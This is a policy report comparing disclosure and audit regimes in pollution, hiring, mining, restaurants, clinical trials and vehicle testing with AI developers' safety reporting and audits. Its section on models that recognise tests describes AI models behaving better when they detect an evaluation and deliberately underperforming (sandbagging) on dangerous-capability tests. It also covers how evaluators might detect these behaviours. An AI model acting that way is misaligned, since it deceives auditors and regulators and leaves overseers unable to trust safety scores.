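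The researchers introduced the features together, so they could not measure the effect of each. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but this evidence is not experimental. The experiment may also have been too short for auditors and the engineers checking them to start colluding. About 30% of plants filed no audit report in a typical year, and the new system did not change that.

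Illinois has adopted few of the features that the researchers tested, and in some respects its rules are weaker than Gujarat's old ones.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The developer, at a negotiated price that cannot depend on the result |
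| Licence | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every two years | No |
| Limit on consecutive years | Three | Researchers made the assignments | None |
| Routine re-checks of the auditor's work | No | 20% of readings | No |

The Gujarat results are not a reliable guide to AI audits. Pollution auditors use standard instruments, so a second team can repeat a reading and expect a similar answer. But two competent teams testing whether a model can help with biological weapons might reach different results because one asked better questions. Gujarat also had dozens of auditors and hundreds of plants, while AI has only a few large frontier developers and would have few qualified auditors. An auditor needs time to learn how such a company works, so assigning a new one every year could be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex clients.

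But the conflict of interest is similar, and so is the temptation to report a result just within the limit. The 49% score of xAI's model, against a limit of 50%, might be innocent. Many such scores across the industry would be suspicious, but developers publish too few numerical limits for outsiders to look for a cluster like the one in Gujarat.

### Compulsory audits of hiring software and online platforms

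New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since 2023. Under Local Law 144, employers that use such software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it every year and must post the results, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

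For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as an applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken it. They called this "null compliance".

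Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them. This is the problem in Dye's model, where a company with bad news can stay silent and look like one with no news. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

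In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints. The review makes it less likely that most of the employers without a posted audit were not covered by the law.

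An AI developer would find it harder to avoid the Illinois audit this way. The law covers developers that exceed set thresholds for computing power and revenue, so outsiders would soon notice a missing audit report.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The first reports appeared in late 2024, mostly from large accounting firms that the platforms had chosen and paid. The rules are strict on paper. Auditors must give reasonable assurance and a separate conclusion on each duty, and the platform must answer their recommendations in writing.

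The overall opinion is less useful because a single negative conclusion makes it negative, so a platform that breaks one minor rule can receive the same opinion as one that ignores the law. Auditors also have no agreed way to measure compliance with some of the most important duties, such as reducing risks to elections or children's wellbeing. Confirming that a platform wrote a risk assessment on time is much easier than judging whether its recommendations harm teenagers. AI auditors will face the same difficulty with catastrophic risk. Because the Act covers every very large platform, there is also no comparison group like Gujarat's to show whether the audits changed platforms' conduct.

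### Models that recognise tests

When an auditor re-runs a safety test, the result is useful only if the model would behave similarly in real use. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could have run its pollution controls harder on the day of the visit. Unannounced checks solved that problem for factories, but they work less well for an AI model that can recognise a test from its content, for example because the scenario is artificial or the files lack the clutter of a real project.

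If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, as some cars' software did in emissions tests, the score will be too favourable. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 10% of real tasks. It recognises 80% of test tasks and always follows the rule in those, but behaves as usual in the rest. Its measured failure rate will be

0.2 × 10% = 2%

A larger test would not help. With 10,000 test tasks, the auditor could calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 2.3%, but the true rate would still be 10%. A second auditor who repeated the test would get the same wrong answer, so their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

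Tests of dangerous abilities can fail in a similar way if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. The model might then score below a capability threshold that its real ability exceeds. Both problems can occur even if the developer is honest and its own staff believe the scores.

Auditors can make tests more realistic by building them from real tasks, and can compare the results with records of how the model behaves in use. Brundage and colleagues also propose that level 2 auditors examine a model's internal workings for signs of sandbagging. These methods help most with common failures. Real use rarely shows how a model responds to someone seriously trying to build a biological weapon, so auditors still depend heavily on artificial tests for the gravest risks.

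In the example of the 60 modified models, if the models could detect that they were being tested, an auditor could still confirm that the developer had run every test it promised, but would find it much harder to conclude from the scores that the models were safe to release.

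## Disclosure laws in other industries: did conduct improve?

An auditor can establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but not whether it would have run them without a law. To measure the effect of a reporting duty, researchers need similar companies that don't have the duty. There are hardly any in AI, because the same few laws cover almost every large frontier developer in America and Europe. Studies of mines, restaurants, drug trials and polluting companies come closer to measuring this effect.

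Several of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose injuries fall by 20% at mines with a new disclosure duty and by 8% at other mines over the same years. Researchers using this method would attribute the difference, 12 percentage points, to the duty. This is correct only if injuries would have changed at the same rate in both groups without the duty, and critics usually dispute that assumption.

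### Mine safety records in financial reports

In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a provision to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. Companies that own mines and file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission must now include serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger at a mine, an American company must announce it within four business days.

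The federal mine safety agency had already been posting all this information online since 2000, but mine by mine, so an investor could not easily add up a company's record. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) could therefore study what happens when a law puts public information in front of more readers. It compared 2,726 mines whose owners had the new reporting duty with 23,533 whose owners did not, using records from 2002 to 2013.

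Citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% relative to the other mines, or from roughly eight per 100 hours to seven. Injuries fell by 13%. Coal mines also produced less per hour worked, which cost their owners about 0.9% of revenue. That cost suggests the mines changed how they worked, not just how they kept records. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* summarises the version of the study published in 2017, which reports changes in the same directions.

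Investors seem to have been part of the reason. When a company announced an imminent danger, its share price fell by an average of 0.41% and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment. Both reactions were stronger than when the news appeared only on the agency's website.

The main weakness is that Congress acted after a disaster, so public anger might have pushed large listed companies to improve even without the new duty. Christensen and colleagues found little sign of this. The two groups of mines had followed similar trends over the previous decade and had responded similarly to a 2006 law that followed similar accidents but applied to every mine.

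Inspectors might also have become reluctant to issue serious citations once companies had to disclose them in financial reports. But they did not issue more minor citations instead, and the fall in injuries suggests that safety did improve. Mines report their own injuries, so under-reporting could explain part of that fall, though serious injuries are hard to hide.

The duty worked alongside a strong inspection system. Federal inspectors visit underground mines at least four times a year and surface mines at least twice, and their findings can lead to fines or closure. Owners did not decide what counted as a violation, and they had to list every serious citation even if it made no difference to investors.

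### Restaurant grades and a disputed health benefit

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. Two months later, county inspectors began giving restaurants a card with an A, B or C for hygiene. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card immediately, while others at first let restaurants choose.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, estimated that restaurants' hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points out of 100, or 5.3%, where displaying the cards was compulsory, and by 3.25 points where it was voluntary. Revenue had not responded to hygiene scores before the cards were introduced, but under compulsory display it rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C.

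Jin and Leslie warned against treating the small difference between compulsory and voluntary display as evidence for unravelling, in which companies reveal their quality without being forced to. They noted that restaurants may have been preparing for a compulsory rule they expected soon.

Scores may also have risen because inspectors gave some restaurants the one extra point that turned a B into an A. The county graded every restaurant at its next inspection, so there was no ungraded group to compare them with. Jin and Leslie therefore checked hospital admissions, which inspectors could not influence. Admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20% in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California.

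In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that the hospital result had been cited in 61% of the debates they identified over whether to adopt restaurant grades. But when they collected more data and corrected the method, the effect disappeared.

The apparent benefit of grading was probably due to the end of a large salmonella outbreak. The outbreak, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single egg ranch, had struck Southern California before the grades began, and cases were still falling afterwards. Between 1997 and 1998 the reported rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the whole state made the decline look like an effect of grading.

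Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had, yet the estimated effect was about as large as in the original study. When they used these counties as the comparison group and corrected the statistical model, the estimated effect of compulsory grading was zero.

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original comparison but accepted that the fall was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues had already tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them, so the outbreak is the more convincing explanation.

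A benefit is still possible, because the estimate of zero has a standard error of 0.10 on a logarithmic scale. The data are compatible with anything from an 18% fall in admissions to a 22% rise. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. But without the hospital result, there is much less reason to think that scores rose because kitchens became cleaner rather than because inspectors became more lenient.

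The evidence that customers respond is stronger. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study in San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with others. A prominent warning reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive another. But grades depend on the quality of the inspections, and *Fudging the Nudge*, which covered more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious flaws in how grading worked in practice.

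### Clinical trials and a penalty nobody has paid

Drug companies and universities have often left disappointing trial results unpublished, which makes treatments look better than they are. A 2007 American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of collecting the main data. For a decade it was unclear which trials the law covered. A rule that took effect in 2017 settled this and allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day.

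DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), checked every trial they could identify as due to report under the rule by September 2019. Of 4,209 trials, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The share reporting on time had stopped improving in July 2018. They estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines, but found no record of any enforcement.

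After adjusting for other trial characteristics, companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time as universities and other non-government sponsors. Sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the odds of those with the fewest. The government's own trials were the least likely to be reported on time, at 31%.

These figures measure compliance with the law but not its effect, because the study had no comparison group. An earlier study found that only 13% of trials reported within a year, but the two rates are not comparable because the earlier study included trials that the law did not cover. DeVito and colleagues also did not check the quality of the results.

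A before-and-after study suggests that the law increased the reporting of results from trials behind approved drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions. Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018) found in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* that sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the law's requirements and for all 41 of the later ones.

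| Trials without a positive result | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 29 | 6 |
| Unpublished | 10 | 0 |
| Published with a misleading interpretation | 7 | 1 |

Six trials are too few to support a firm conclusion about misleading publication, and other pressures on sponsors may have grown over the same years. The rise in posted results is too large to be due to chance. These sponsors were also asking the FDA to approve a drug, which gave them a stronger reason to satisfy the agency than a university with no product to sell would have.

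Reporting still has large gaps. In March 2026 the FDA reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers to disclose results from over 3,000 trials. According to dpa-AFX's *FDA Reminds 2200 Sponsors And Researchers To Disclose Trial Results* (2026), the agency found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were highly likely to fall under the reporting law. DeVito and colleagues' figure for 2019 was 36%, but they defined the group differently, so the drop may not be a real improvement.

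By summer 2026, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight formal notices of noncompliance and no fines. The agency sent two more notices in October, to Duchesnay and Addex, as Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines had petitioned for tougher enforcement, and the FDA agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused to start imposing fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

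Yet the FDA's few notices seem to work, as the campaign group UAEM says they have usually led sponsors to comply. A credible threat against a named sponsor may therefore be enough to make it comply, but the FDA has made only about ten such threats in more than five years.

### Promises that nobody checked

Companies had even more freedom in two voluntary programmes. In one, the US Department of Energy ran a register from the mid-1990s where companies could report cuts in their greenhouse-gas emissions. A company could report on a single project instead of its total emissions and choose the baseline for measuring the cut.

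*Strategic Environmental Disclosure* (Eun-Hee Kim and Thomas Lyon, 2011) compared what electric utilities reported with what they emitted. As a group, the utilities that filed reports claimed reductions while their emissions rose. Utilities that did not file reports reduced their emissions over the same period.

A participant could truthfully report a reduction while its total emissions rose. Suppose a utility's emissions rise from 100 units to 108, but would have reached 110 if it had not converted one plant to gas. It can report a cut of two units from that project, and a reader of the register would never learn about the overall increase of eight.

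Utilities chose whether to join the register, so the comparison does not show that it raised emissions. Growing companies may have had more reason to advertise their good projects. Kim and Lyon found that participation had no significant effect on changes in carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity. The register seems to have changed what companies said about their emissions more than the emissions themselves.

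The American chemical industry's trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The programme went beyond reporting by requiring members to adopt codes of good practice on matters such as pollution and accidents. But it had no explicit penalties for members that fell short, and it did not require independent certification until the 2000s.

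In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used federal data on toxic emissions from more than 3,000 plants between 1987 and 1996. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Members of the industry's self-regulation programme tended to be dirtier than non-members, and they improved more slowly after it began.

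King and Lenox suggest that weak performers joined to benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. But companies reported the emissions data themselves, and members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to account for such differences in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. Nobody has convincingly explained why joining would make a plant dirtier, so the safer conclusion is that the programme did not reduce pollution in those years.

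### When companies follow through

Some companies keep such promises. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants that reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency and committed to self-policing. In return, the agency reduces or waives penalties. Short and Toffel examined which plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 later complied better.

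Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through, although these are the plants a regulator would most want to reform.

Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can support ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it. Their evidence is observational. Plants decided whether to make the commitment and regulators decided where to inspect, so unmeasured differences between plants could explain part of the pattern. Still, the result fits the Gujarat experiment, where more accurate audits reduced pollution mainly at the plants with the most reason to fear the regulator.

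*Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), by Christopher Marquis, Toffel and Yanhua Zhou, studied selective disclosure by comparing the share of environmental indicators that a company disclosed with the share of its estimated environmental damage that those indicators covered. The data were for 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries, from 2004 to 2007.

For example, a company might disclose 12 of 20 indicators, or 60%. If those 12 account for only 15% of the damage it causes, the gap is 45 percentage points, and the company looks open without disclosing most of the damage.

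One study found that companies causing more environmental damage were less likely to disclose selectively, particularly in countries where they faced more scrutiny and more exposure to global norms. This is probably because critics watch notorious polluters and would catch omissions. But the study measured how candidly companies reported their damage, and a company can disclose all of it and go on causing it. The result also depends on an outside firm's estimates of the damage that companies did not disclose.

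### How AI reporting compares

The cases differ in whether anyone can measure the outcome, whether readers can act on what they learn, whether someone inspects, and whether a breach has consequences. These differences could explain the results.

| Case | Measurable outcome | Readers able to act | Inspection | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety records | Yes: citations and injuries | Yes: investors | Yes: at least two to four visits a year | Yes: fines and closures | Fewer citations and injuries |
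| Restaurant grades | Partly: scores, but illness is hard to trace | Yes: diners | Yes: about two visits a year | Yes: closures for very low scores | Higher scores; health benefit disputed |
| Clinical trial results | Yes: whether results are on the register | Weak | Limited | Large fines in law, none imposed | 41% on time in 2019 |
| Greenhouse-gas register | Yes, but companies chose the measure | Weak | None | None | Reported cuts while emissions rose |
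| Responsible Care | Yes: toxic emissions | Weak | No independent certification at first | None | Slower improvement than non-members |

Nobody has compared AI developers with and without a reporting duty, so applying these features to AI is inference, not a research finding.

| Feature | AI reporting in the US states | AI reporting in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcome | Partly: test results and filter failures, but not the risk of catastrophe | The same |
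| Readers able to act | Weak: summaries for the public, confidential incident reports for the state | Stronger: the AI Office receives full reports and can ask questions |
| Inspection | None in California and New York; auditors whom developers hire in Illinois from 2028 | The AI Office can evaluate models, but by early December had only requested information |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in two states; none so far | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; none so far |

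On this comparison, the state laws have weak versions of all four features. Their fines look most like those for unreported clinical trials, which the law allows but no one has had to pay. But SB 53 is less than a year old, while the trial-reporting rule has been in force for nearly ten years. The European rules are stronger as written, and the AI Office's requests show that at least one regulator is reading the reports.

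Developers will probably file their reports on time, since a missing report would be obvious and large, experienced sponsors complied best in the clinical trials data. The greenhouse-gas register is a better guide to what may go wrong, because its participants chose which projects to report and which baseline to use, much as AI developers choose their own tests and thresholds. State law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer might not break that rule by selecting accurate results that look favourable.

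Readers of AI reports also have less reason to act than diners, who can avoid food poisoning by eating elsewhere. Customers get almost no such protection by switching to a safer chatbot. Investors may respond more strongly, as they did to mine safety records, if they expect an incident to lead to fines, lawsuits or lost business.

Five cases are too few to establish which feature matters most, especially as the mines and restaurants had some form of all four. The trials law is the most useful contrast. Anyone can check the register and the possible fines are enormous, yet many sponsors still ignored the deadline. That suggests regulators need to use their powers at least occasionally. But tougher enforcement would also give developers more reason to improve their published figures without making their models safer.

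## Reporting targets in other sectors: how measured performance was distorted

Hospitals, schools and carmakers have all had strong incentives to improve a published figure, and researchers have found that some did so without improving what it was supposed to measure. English ambulance services altered recorded response times that fell just outside a limit. American heart surgeons chose healthier patients, teachers in Chicago changed pupils' answers, and European carmakers prepared their cars for a laboratory test. Companies that sell sustainability-linked bonds have a simpler option, which is to choose a goal they already expect to reach. AI developers have a similar incentive when a test score determines whether they must add expensive safeguards.

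### Results just inside a limit

In 2001 the British government began giving National Health Service (NHS) organisations in England star ratings, based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers of badly rated organisations faced public shaming and a greater risk of losing their jobs. From 2002–03, a key target for ambulance services was to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The target dated from 1996, but before the ratings some services had reached only 40% of these emergencies in time. By the end of the first rated year, the worst service reached nearly 70%.

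In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) examined how far such improvements were real. They drew partly on health inspectors' counts of ambulance calls by response time. Traffic and distance vary, so the counts should fall gradually as times get longer. At some services they instead spiked at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had recorded times between eight and nine minutes as less than eight. The inspectors found evidence of such "corrections" at a third of ambulance services.

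Small alterations can turn a failure into a pass. For example, a service that reached 70% of patients in time and another 6% within the next minute could meet the target by altering the recorded times for only that 6%.

Services could also raise the figure without altering any times. The rules were unclear about when the clock started and which emergencies counted as life-threatening. Some services put fewer than 10% of their emergency calls in that category, and others more than 50%. Critics also alleged that some services had moved ambulance depots from the countryside to towns, which would have brought help to many patients sooner but left rural patients waiting longer.

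Nobody had systematically audited the data behind the ratings, so Bevan and Hood could not estimate how much of the reported improvement was false. They called this gap an "audit hole" and suspected that central government preferred not to check.

### Easier cases

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart-bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, because hospitals that take the most serious cases will have more deaths. But doctors know things about their patients that do not appear in the data, so a surgeon can improve the adjusted rate without operating any better by turning away people who look frailer than their records suggest.

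Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested for this using the records of elderly patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994. They used hospital spending on each patient in the previous year as a measure of how ill the patient had been. After publication began, this figure fell by 4% to 5% among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania, relative to other states. It did not fall among patients admitted with heart attacks, so a healthier local population does not explain the change.

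Hospitals have little chance to choose which heart attack patients they admit, because a heart attack is an emergency. Dranove and colleagues followed everyone who had one, so they could include people whom surgeons had declined to operate on.

| Patients | Change after publication, relative to other states |
|---|---|
| Everyone who had a bypass | Deaths within a year fell by about 1 percentage point |
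| Everyone who had a heart attack | No fall in deaths; readmissions for heart failure rose by 0.5 points |
| Heart-attack patients who had also been in hospital the year before | Readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 points |

Earlier studies had looked only at patients who had bypass surgery, and concluded that publication had dramatically improved care. Dranove and colleagues reproduced that result with their own data, but attributed it to surgeons choosing healthier patients. The number of bypasses among heart-attack patients rose, and healthier patients accounted for the whole increase.

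One benefit of publication was that severely ill patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals. Dranove and colleagues treated teaching status as a rough sign of higher quality. Their data cover only the first few years, and they caution that the long-run effects could be positive.

### Falsified results

In 1996 Chicago's school system began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading. It also started making pupils in some grades repeat a year if they failed reading or mathematics. The tests were multiple-choice, and school staff tidied the answer sheets before sending them in for marking, so they could easily change answers.

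In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt searched pupils' test answers from 1993 to 2000 for signs of cheating by teachers. If a teacher changes a class's answers, the class's scores should jump that year and then rise very little or fall the next, because the pupils have not learned more. The answer sheets should also show odd patterns. Many pupils may give identical answers to a run of difficult questions, or get hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

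An excellent teacher can also produce a jump in scores, and odd answers can arise by chance. In most classrooms, unusual jumps and odd answers were almost unrelated. But in the classrooms with the most suspicious answers, unusual jumps were far more common than expected from that weak relationship. Jacob and Levitt treated the excess as cheating and estimated that it occurred in 4% to 5% of classrooms each year.

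That estimate is probably too low. When the researchers simulated cheating by correcting six answers for half the pupils in a class, their method detected it less than 60% of the time.

In 2002 the school system let researchers check the method by retesting more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the ordinary test, under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating.

| Classrooms | Gain in reading since 2001, ordinary test | Gain since 2001, retest |
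|---|---|---|
| Large gain and suspicious answers | 28.8 points | 12.6 points |
| Suspicious answers without a large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain and normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The classes most likely to have cheated lost more than half their gains. Classes with large gains and normal answers kept theirs, so the method could distinguish cheating from good teaching.

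Cheating also responded to incentives. After the 1996 reforms, it rose sharply in low-achieving classes, which were most at risk, but not in average or strong ones. The school system did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during those years, so the threat of doing so was enough to have this effect.

### Performing for the test

For about a decade, European carmakers had to show buyers a fuel-consumption figure from a standard laboratory test. In 2007 the European Union announced limits on carbon emissions, measured by the same test, with heavy fines for exceeding them, and many countries began basing car taxes on the test results.

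Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the official figures with fuel use on the road. They used data on 24 million usable purchases by 266,000 drivers from a Dutch company whose customers paid for fuel with a card and entered the car's mileage at the pump.

Cars released in the late 1990s used about 12% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory. For cars released in 2014, the gap was almost 55%, so a car officially rated at 4 litres per 100 kilometres would have used about 6.2. Reynaert and Sallee calculated that around 65% of the apparent improvement since the new policies appeared only in test results.

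Carmakers could do much of this without breaking a clear rule. They paid the laboratories that ran the tests, and the rules did not expressly forbid submitting a modified car. According to press and industry accounts, they taped over seams, removed side mirrors and over-inflated the tyres.

The new policies applied to all similar cars, which left no comparison group, so the evidence for gaming is largely the timing of the gap's growth. The gap was small and fairly stable while the test served mainly to inform buyers, and grew quickly once the result affected fines and taxes. All ten of the largest brands in the data showed a substantial increase. When Reynaert and Sallee adjusted for changes in driving conditions, the mix of models and the age of cars, the gap still grew by 34 to 46 percentage points, depending on which of these they included. Most of the drivers had company cars and did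 not pay for their own fuel, but this could explain the increase only if their driving had changed over the years.

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted fitting about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the software weakened the controls, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. American researchers had found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

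Simulations that Reynaert and Sallee published in 2021 suggest that car buyers gained overall from false efficiency ratings, even when the ratings fooled them. Gaming the ratings cost carmakers less than selling more efficient cars, and buyers benefited through lower prices. The harm fell on everyone affected by the extra emissions. An AI developer's customers could gain in a similar way if an inflated safety score let them use a more capable model sooner, so they may have little reason to expose it.

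### Easy targets

A company that issues a sustainability-linked bond promises to meet a goal it has chosen, such as cutting its emissions by a certain date. *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (2026) explains that the company can spend the money on anything, but the interest it pays depends on whether it meets the goal. According to the World Bank, an outside party typically verifies the result. These bonds therefore resemble performance-linked disclosure with a penalty for missing the goal. The evidence on them comes mostly from market reports and is weaker than the evidence on schools or cars.

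GlobalCapital's *In defence of SLBs* summarises critics' arguments that many of the goals are too easy and that the penalties are too small or start too late. The typical penalty is an extra 0.25 percentage points of interest, according to ABN AMRO's *Sustainability-linked bond market at a crossroads*. On a €500 million bond, that is €1.25 million a year. If the penalty applied only for the last two years, the company would save money by missing any goal that cost more than €2.5 million to reach.

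Companies also choose how to measure success. Capital Monitor reports that the emissions intensity of Suzano, a Brazilian pulp and paper company, fell in 2020 because production rose, not because emissions fell. Suppose a company's emissions rise by 5% while its output rises by 20%. Its emissions per tonne of product fall by 12.5%, so it might meet an intensity target even though it is polluting more.

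Yet some companies have had to pay investors more after missing their targets. Greece's Public Power Corporation missed the 2022 target attached to €775 million of its debt, which added about €4 million a year to its interest, according to S&P Global (2023). Sustainable Investor's *Missed targets show a debt market in transition* reports that, more recently, Air France-KLM and the hotel group Accor also missed emissions targets and owed investors penalty payments.

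GlobalCapital's *SLBs are missing targets. Good* argues that missed targets on sustainability-linked bonds disprove the belief that the targets are too easy. The misses do show that some targets carried a real risk of failure. But a company that meets its target may have worked hard, or it may have chosen a target it was already likely to reach. To tell which, a researcher would have to compare the target with the progress the company seemed likely to make when it issued the bond.

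### Targets that shortened waits

The English star ratings also covered waits for planned hospital treatment, where results were much better. The government cut the maximum wait from 18 months in 2000 to 6 months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE's *You Don’t Always Get What You Want*. Scotland had a very similar health system but did not adopt these targets, so researchers could use it for comparison.

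In *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) compared the shares of patients on waiting lists in England and Scotland who had waited more than 6, 9 and 12 months. Both published and unpublished data showed that the targets reduced these shares in England relative to Scotland, though the estimates differed.

Hospitals do not appear to have achieved this by neglecting care that the government monitored less closely. In a further comparison with Scotland, *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) found no apparent decline in other aspects of patient care.

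A national average can hide serious harm in one place. Bevan and Hood cite a parliamentary report on a major hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

Bevan (2009), in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, answered no and argued that targets had brought real improvements in care. According to an LSE account of Bevan's research, by 2002 waits had fallen in England, although inspectors suspected hospitals there of gaming, and had risen in Wales, which had no star ratings.

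Waiting times may also be unusually well suited to targets, because patients want a shorter wait for its own sake. A hospital that really shortens its waits has therefore achieved at least part of the target's purpose. A model's score on a safety test matters only if it predicts what the model will do when a criminal uses it or when no one is supervising it.

### Telling gaming from improvement

Researchers can check a reported figure against a second measure of the same thing that carries no reward or penalty. English emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. By 2004–05, official figures put the share at 96%, but only 77% of patients in a national survey reported waiting less than four hours, up from 69% two years earlier. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but the survey results suggest that departments did become faster, though they were still slower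 than they claimed.

The second measure should also cover the people or products that the reported figure leaves out. A survey of bypass patients would have missed the people surgeons turned away, but the records of all heart-attack patients included them.

Checking whether results bunch at a limit is easier, because it requires only a known limit and many results. But bunching can have an honest cause. Waits in English emergency departments also bunched at the four-hour limit. Some staff may have falsified times, but others may have hurried to treat patients who were about to exceed the limit, which would have shortened those patients' waits. The spike in ambulance times is harder to explain honestly, because crews cannot control traffic well enough to arrive just inside eight minutes so often.

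Unannounced checks can establish what happened in a particular case. In 2002, Britain's Audit Commission spot-checked waiting-list data at 41 NHS organisations and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Statistics alone could hardly have shown which errors were deliberate. Bevan and Hood recommend making some checks random, so that managers know the rules but cannot predict when they will be checked.

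### Checks on AI developers' published results

Outsiders could already run some of these tests on AI developers, at least in part. Others need records that only the developers have.

| Check | Data needed | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a published score with the score on new questions of equal difficulty | The same model version and settings; for dangerous abilities, a version without filters | Partly: anyone can test a released model with its filters on |
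| See whether tests with worrying results disappear from later reports | Successive transparency reports; a list of all tests, including unpublished ones | Partly: only for tests the developer has published before |
| Look for odd patterns in the answers | The model's answer to each question, and how hard each question is | Rarely |
| Look for scores that bunch at a threshold | Numerical scores and limits for many models, including unreleased versions | No |
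| Test the safeguards without warning | An ordinary customer's account; legal powers or consent for internal models | Yes, for released models |
| Check whether a threshold was easy when the developer set it | Dated scores from before and after that point | Sometimes |

The nearest equivalent of Chicago's retest would be to give a model new questions of the same kind as those in a well-known safety test. If the model scores much better on the well-known test, its developer may have trained it on those questions, deliberately or by accident. One such gap would prove little, because the new questions might be harder. A gap that widened across several models after the score began to trigger costly safeguards would be much stronger evidence, as it was for cars. Since some models recognise tests, researchers would also want a measure from real use, like the Dutch fuel records, but developers hold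 most of the data on real use.

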